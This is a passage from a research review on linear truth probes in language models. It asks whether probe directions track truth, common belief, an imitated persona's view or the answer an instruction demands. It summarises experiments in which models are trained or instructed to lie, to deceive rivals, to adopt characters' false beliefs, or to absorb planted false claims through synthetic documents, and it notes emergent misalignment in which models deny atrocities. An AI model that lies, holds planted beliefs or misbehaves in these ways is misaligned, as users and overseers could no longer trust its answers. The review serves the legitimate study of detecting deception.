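| A truth that most people reject | +1 | −1 | *a* − *b* |

A probe could also detect a mixture of truth and common belief. With weights of *a* = 0.7 on truth and *b* = 0.5 on common belief, it would give a misconception a score of −0.2, compared with −1.2 for an ordinary falsehood. It would correctly classify both as false, but the misconception's smaller margin would reveal the influence of common belief.

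No published experiment appears to have trained a probe on plain facts and then tested it on both misconceptions and truths that most people reject. TruthfulQA contains many misconceptions, but researchers have usually trained and tested probes on the same benchmark, where the wording helps to identify the true answers. Suitable pairs of statements are also difficult to write. When Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write false answers that began with denials, they had to tell it to avoid true sentences such as "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon".

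The closest evidence comes from further training models on documents that assert false claims. *Social Priors* and *Believe It or Not* found that this shifts a truth direction towards those claims. The models in *Believe It or Not* also acted on such claims. After training on documents that gave 450°F instead of 350°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes, a model used the wrong temperature in related tasks such as writing code for an oven. The probes may therefore have detected what the model had come to treat as true. Even so, the shift is evidence against a direction that tracks truth independently of the training documents, at least for plausible claims.

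The synthetic documents in *Believe It or Not* were both numerous and authoritative in style, so the results cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of apparent reliability. They therefore do not show that a direction follows the majority of the text. *Believe It or Not* cites earlier work in which models resolved conflicting claims partly by how often each one appeared, and other work in which they favoured sources that seemed trustworthy.

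*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* offers some evidence that truth probes do not simply track what people believe. It trained a probe to separate false claims that people of a past era believed from false claims that they did not, and this probe was almost perpendicular to the truth probe. The models therefore represent whether people once believed a claim along a different direction from the one that separates ordinary truths and falsehoods. But both groups of claims are now known to be false, so modern writers probably reject both, and the comparison cannot rule out that the truth probe tracks what most people accept today. Measuring the angle between the probes is also a weaker test than checking whether the truth probe gives the two groups similar scores.

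A direct test would also need to distinguish what people believe from what is written, since a model learns only from text. Many people may believe a popular myth even if most written discussions of it are refutations. OLMo would suit such a test because it has a base version and researchers can search its training data, as Haller and colleagues did to check their measure of perplexity. Researchers could count how many passages present each misconception as true and how many as false, confirm that the model can produce the correct answer, and then apply a probe trained on unrelated facts. If the probe classified misconceptions as false even when most of the relevant passages presented them as true, agreement with the majority of the text could not explain its success.

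## Does the direction carry the model's own view or that of the speaker it imitates?

A language model learns from text by astronomers and text by people who think the Earth is flat. To predict both, it may represent what each kind of writer believes. A probe might then pick up the beliefs of whichever speaker the model is imitating, and the model might have no view of its own. Most experiments so far cannot detect this because they use statements like "The city of Paris is in France." Almost anyone who wrote that would believe it, so the speaker's view and the truth coincide.

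*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes the Persona Selection Model, a theory that post-training selects and refines one assistant persona from the many that a model learned during text prediction. If this is right, the same problem applies to chatbots, because their answers are also those of an imitated speaker. Farquhar and colleagues had already found unsupervised probes that predicted the opinion of a character named Alice. A probe trained on labelled facts might behave differently, and researchers have since applied such probes to models that play characters with false beliefs.

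### Historical characters

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gave two post-trained models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, the personas of ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types of people from past eras, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, the researchers collected 120 false claims that people of the time believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that they would have rejected. One of the believed claims for Darwin is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". If the probe detects only truth, adopting a persona should change its scores for both groups equally, because all the claims are false.

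The researchers induced the personas in four ways:

- a prompt describing the character's identity, period, style and knowledge
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the character's name
- further training on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, which trains the model on answers guided by a written account of the character's worldview, and then on its self-descriptions in character

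For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow data such as bad medical advice.

Llama mostly adopted the personas. It answered all the questions about its identity in character when prompted, and 98.4% of them after training on in-character answers. With 32 biographical questions and answers, it answered only 50.4% in character.

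The researchers measured changes in the activations with probe scores, which they rescaled so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also made the model assert each false claim, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often it stood by the claim. Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama.

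| Further training | Shift of false claims towards true | Claims defended (%) | Later answers consistent with the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because its shift of +0.28 is for different claims, which deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them. The figure for Open Character Training is uncertain because the paper gives the same number elsewhere for the difference between believed and rejected claims at an earlier layer.

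Training on in-character answers raised the score of the period's false beliefs by 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. The period's true beliefs scored 0.86 after the training. If the model had fully adopted the character's view, the false beliefs would have scored about 0.86 too, so the training moved them roughly a tenth of the way. The model's behaviour fits this result, since it defended 64.9% of the true claims but gave up most of the false ones when challenged, often while staying in character.

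Open Character Training had a larger effect. The model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before, and a probe refitted to its activations gave lower truth scores to truths that people in the character's period had rejected. With enough training, a character's view can therefore begin to change the probe's readings.

### A large gap from small shifts

The study also reports a "protection gap" of +0.86 for prompting and +0.93 for training on in-character answers, which seems to conflict with the small shifts. The gap is

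(change in score of believed falsehoods) − (change in score of rejected falsehoods).

It uses the probe's raw scores instead of the scale from 0 to 1, and it can be large even when both groups fall. The following changes are from layer 30 of Llama:

| Kind of statement | Prompt | In-character answers |
|---|---|---|
| False, believed at the time | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| False, rejected at the time | −1.88 | −1.67 |
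| True, accepted at the time | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Simple facts, true in any period | −2.38 | −2.55 |

With the prompt, the gap at this layer is −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97, although the believed falsehoods also scored lower than they did without it. Even simple facts scored lower, probably because changing the format moves all the activations along the direction. The persona therefore had a selective effect but did not make the model represent the character's errors as true.

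The layer 30 figures illustrate the calculation but are a poor measure of truth, because the probe was trained on plain text and did no better than chance at that layer on statements in chat format. The gaps of +0.86 and +0.93 come from layer 56, where the probe did work on chat-format statements, and they were positive for all 15 personas.

The researchers caution that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. This matters because they trained the probes on straightforward facts, whereas the beliefs of a past era are falsehoods that sound plausible. A prompt about Darwin could make talk of the aether more likely, which would produce a protection gap without any change in what the model represents as true.

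Von Klinski and colleagues also raise the concern that the model was reading the claims rather than asserting them, because the claims appeared in the user's message. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that placing the claims in the model's own turn did not change the results significantly.

### What earlier sentences assert

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how context other than a persona, in this case a single earlier statement, affects a truth probe. They used the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and both the base and post-trained versions of OLMo-7B. One example prompt contains a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, followed by a statement that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and then a proposed answer.

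In Llama-2-7B, mass-mean probes trained on prompts without premises assigned an answer an average probability of 0.49 when the prompt had no premises. The average rose to 0.71 when premises supported the answer and fell to 0.31 when they contradicted it. A direction found without this context therefore responds to what the context states, as a reader's judgement would.

However, much of the response did not depend on the content of the premises. Replacing a premise with an unrelated one still moved the probability 79% as far as the original premise did, and replacing it with random characters moved it 68% as far. Instructions can also disturb a probe. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on plain facts performed considerably differently from layer to layer once the prompt asked whether a statement was correct.

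Schouten and colleagues also labelled some of the true premises "incorrect". This label should change a model's assessment of the answer only if the model relies on the text rather than on its own assessment of the premise. In the later layers, the post-trained OLMo followed the label much more than the base version did. Some of the tendency to rely on what a text asserts may therefore come from post-training.

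The direction also affects the model's reasoning. When the activations for true premises in Llama-2-13B were shifted towards "false", the probability of the answers that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points.

### Directions that turn round

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, completely reversed a linear probe's readings in the post-trained model Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and read the activation at the answer. With no earlier conversation, the probe clearly separated right from wrong answers.

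They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of wrong answers. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, then added up the differences. The total went from positive to negative, so the probe now scored wrong answers higher overall. The model's accuracy also fell, from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probe had followed the model's output.

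Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, examined where in the model this reversal occurs. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to be honest or to lie, and in each condition calculated a direction from the mean difference between true and false statements. The two directions were roughly parallel in the earlier layers, then became perpendicular, and were nearly opposite in the later layers. The same thing happened when they told the model to agree with a user's false opinion. They conclude that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to suit the instruction.

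A similar rotation appeared when the task was to identify whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. This suggests that the later direction depends on the required answer, whether or not the task involves truth. The later layers may only encode the upcoming answer, and an instruction to lie reverses that answer.

Copying the activations of a handful of middle-layer attention heads from lying runs into honest ones was enough to make the model lie, and it also rotated the direction. Yang and colleagues note that this suggests a common cause but does not establish that the rotation itself changes the answer.

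### Truth and the required answer

The model may still represent the truth despite these reversals. Jayabahu (2026) explains why in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, using a game in which a prompt tells the model whether a flag is set to 0 or 1. The model should report the value correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival.

| Questioner | True value | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
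| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the ally rows, the true value and the required answer are identical, so a probe trained only on those rows would receive the same labels whichever of the two it was meant to detect. In the rival rows, the two are opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the true value on those rows has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the required answer.

Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B with rewards for honest answers to allies and false ones to rivals, until it answered every rival falsely. In the final layer, a probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer with rivals and 0.006 for the true value, so the low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

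A probe trained on allies and rivals together had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true value. Mixed training helps because the labels for the true value and the required answer are no longer identical. The mixed probe also cannot succeed by adding up the required answer and the questioner's role, because no weighted sum of the two correctly classifies all four combinations of answer and role. The same was true of probability and the word "not".

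The comparison is limited because the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, some of which were labelled examples with rivals. The prompt also states the flag's value, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt rather than anything like a judgement of truth. Because the model was trained to deceive, the result does not show what text prediction alone produces.

A probe trained only on allies does not always track the required answer. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the flag, such a probe still had an AUROC of 0.815 for the true value. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on the same rival trials, one refitted to a particular prompt and one carried over from a different prompt. Both were perfectly accurate with allies, but with rivals the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the carried-over probe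 had an AUROC of 0.986.

Open Character Training raised the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs, whether the probe was refitted or came from the original model. It lowered the scores for truths the character would have rejected only when the probe was refitted. The larger shift under emergent misalignment appeared with both probes.

### Conversations that change the role

Lampinen and colleagues also suspected that their first direction tracked the expected answer. They therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that the right answer was not always the expected one. Then they replayed two conversations to the model. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

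The probe still favoured the right answers to general science questions, but it came to favour the wrong ones on questions related to each conversation. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on questions about the chakra conversation but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. Mixed training removed one source of confusion but did not make the direction independent of the role.

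When a script had the model argue both for and against its own consciousness, the probe's output switched back and forth with the side the model was arguing. The effect was much weaker after the model had apparently written a science fiction story, even one about a conscious language model. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes come from playing a role rather than from a more fundamental change in the model's knowledge. They also found that steering along a direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

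Some of the reversals may not be errors. The answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) depends on who "you" refers to. If the question is addressed to a conscious character, "yes" is the right answer within the role, and even a genuine truth direction might favour it. This explanation doesn't apply to a reversal on whether chakras have spiritual power, because that answer doesn't depend on who is speaking.

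A persona can also affect how probes rate claims about the wider world. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia articles, without assigning a persona. They then told the post-trained model Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and applied the probes to 360 statements on subjects such as climate change and election integrity. The probes' ratings slanted towards the persona's politics.

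Two differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to conflict with the small effect of historical personas. Kozlowski and colleagues used disputed claims, on which the model's default view may be less firm. They also read the activations just before the model replied, where a probe may detect the upcoming verdict, while the probes for historical personas read the activations at the end of the statement.

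### Eight probes on characters with false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether published probes could identify falsehoods that a model writes in character. They used three post-trained models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) and 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They kept only questions that the ordinary assistant consistently answered correctly and called its answers the model's "default belief". The probes had to rank these answers above the character's false ones.

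Most of the probes reached AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But a probe could score well in this set-up by recognising the prompt, since every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true one followed the assistant's. The researchers removed this clue by placing both answers after the character's prompt.

They also created three tests in which the right answer lacks something that usually accompanies it:

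- Likelihood: earlier examples make the wrong answer more probable.
- Character's belief: the prompt says, for example, that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- Compliance: the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right one does not. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's two possible answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama and some of the probes, described by their training data. The second row is an adaptation of the first for chatbots.

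| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
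| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes fell below 0.5 once both answers followed the same prompt, so they tended to prefer the character's falsehoods. The probe trained on plain statements, the kind that Marks and Tegmark used, was not much better than guessing, but it did very well when the wrong answer was more likely. This counts against the concern that such probes only detect likelihood, at least for the simple questions in this test. The probe nearly reversed on the compliance test, which suggests that it partly tracks whether an answer does what the prompt asks.

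Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe was trained on factual statements, their negations, and questions for which the prompt required a wrong answer. As in Jayabahu's game, this mixture separated truth from the required answer. The training examples were designed to keep the probe from confusing truth with likelihood or compliance, so its perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with characters is more informative, because none of the training examples involved a character. The character score remained above 0.9 for all three models.

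A probe can pass all three tests and still fail in other settings. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed them almost perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.171 when both answers followed a character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so their new probe might still reverse over a long conversation.

### The assistant as another speaker

These results suggest that the model's representation of settled facts persists when the speaker changes. The new probe separated the assistant's right answers from the falsehoods of characters absent from its training data, and the model still represented general facts the same way in conversations that reversed its representation of other claims. Honest and lying runs also share a direction in the earlier layers, which could explain how the model keeps this information while it prepares a false answer.

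The results with political personas and role-play conversations, and the failures of older probes, are evidence against treating a direction found from plain statements as the model's own view. They are weaker evidence that the model has no representation independent of the speaker, because a different direction may still separate true statements from false ones. Open Character Training and emergent misalignment pose a harder problem because both changed how the models reasoned and what they defended, as well as the probe readings.

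Even the new probe's success does not establish that it detects truth. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant did not consistently answer correctly, so the truth and the assistant's view always agree in their data. A probe for what the assistant would say would score just as well. Testing the probe on misconceptions that the assistant repeats but a character rejects would separate truth from the assistant's view.

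All of these role-play experiments used post-trained models, so they did not test base models, which have no post-trained assistant persona. The closest evidence comes from the quirky models that Mallen and colleagues made from base models. Probes on those models could read both Alice's correct answer and Bob's wrong one. This suggests that a model can represent several speakers' answers at once, but it does not show that any of those answers is the model's own.
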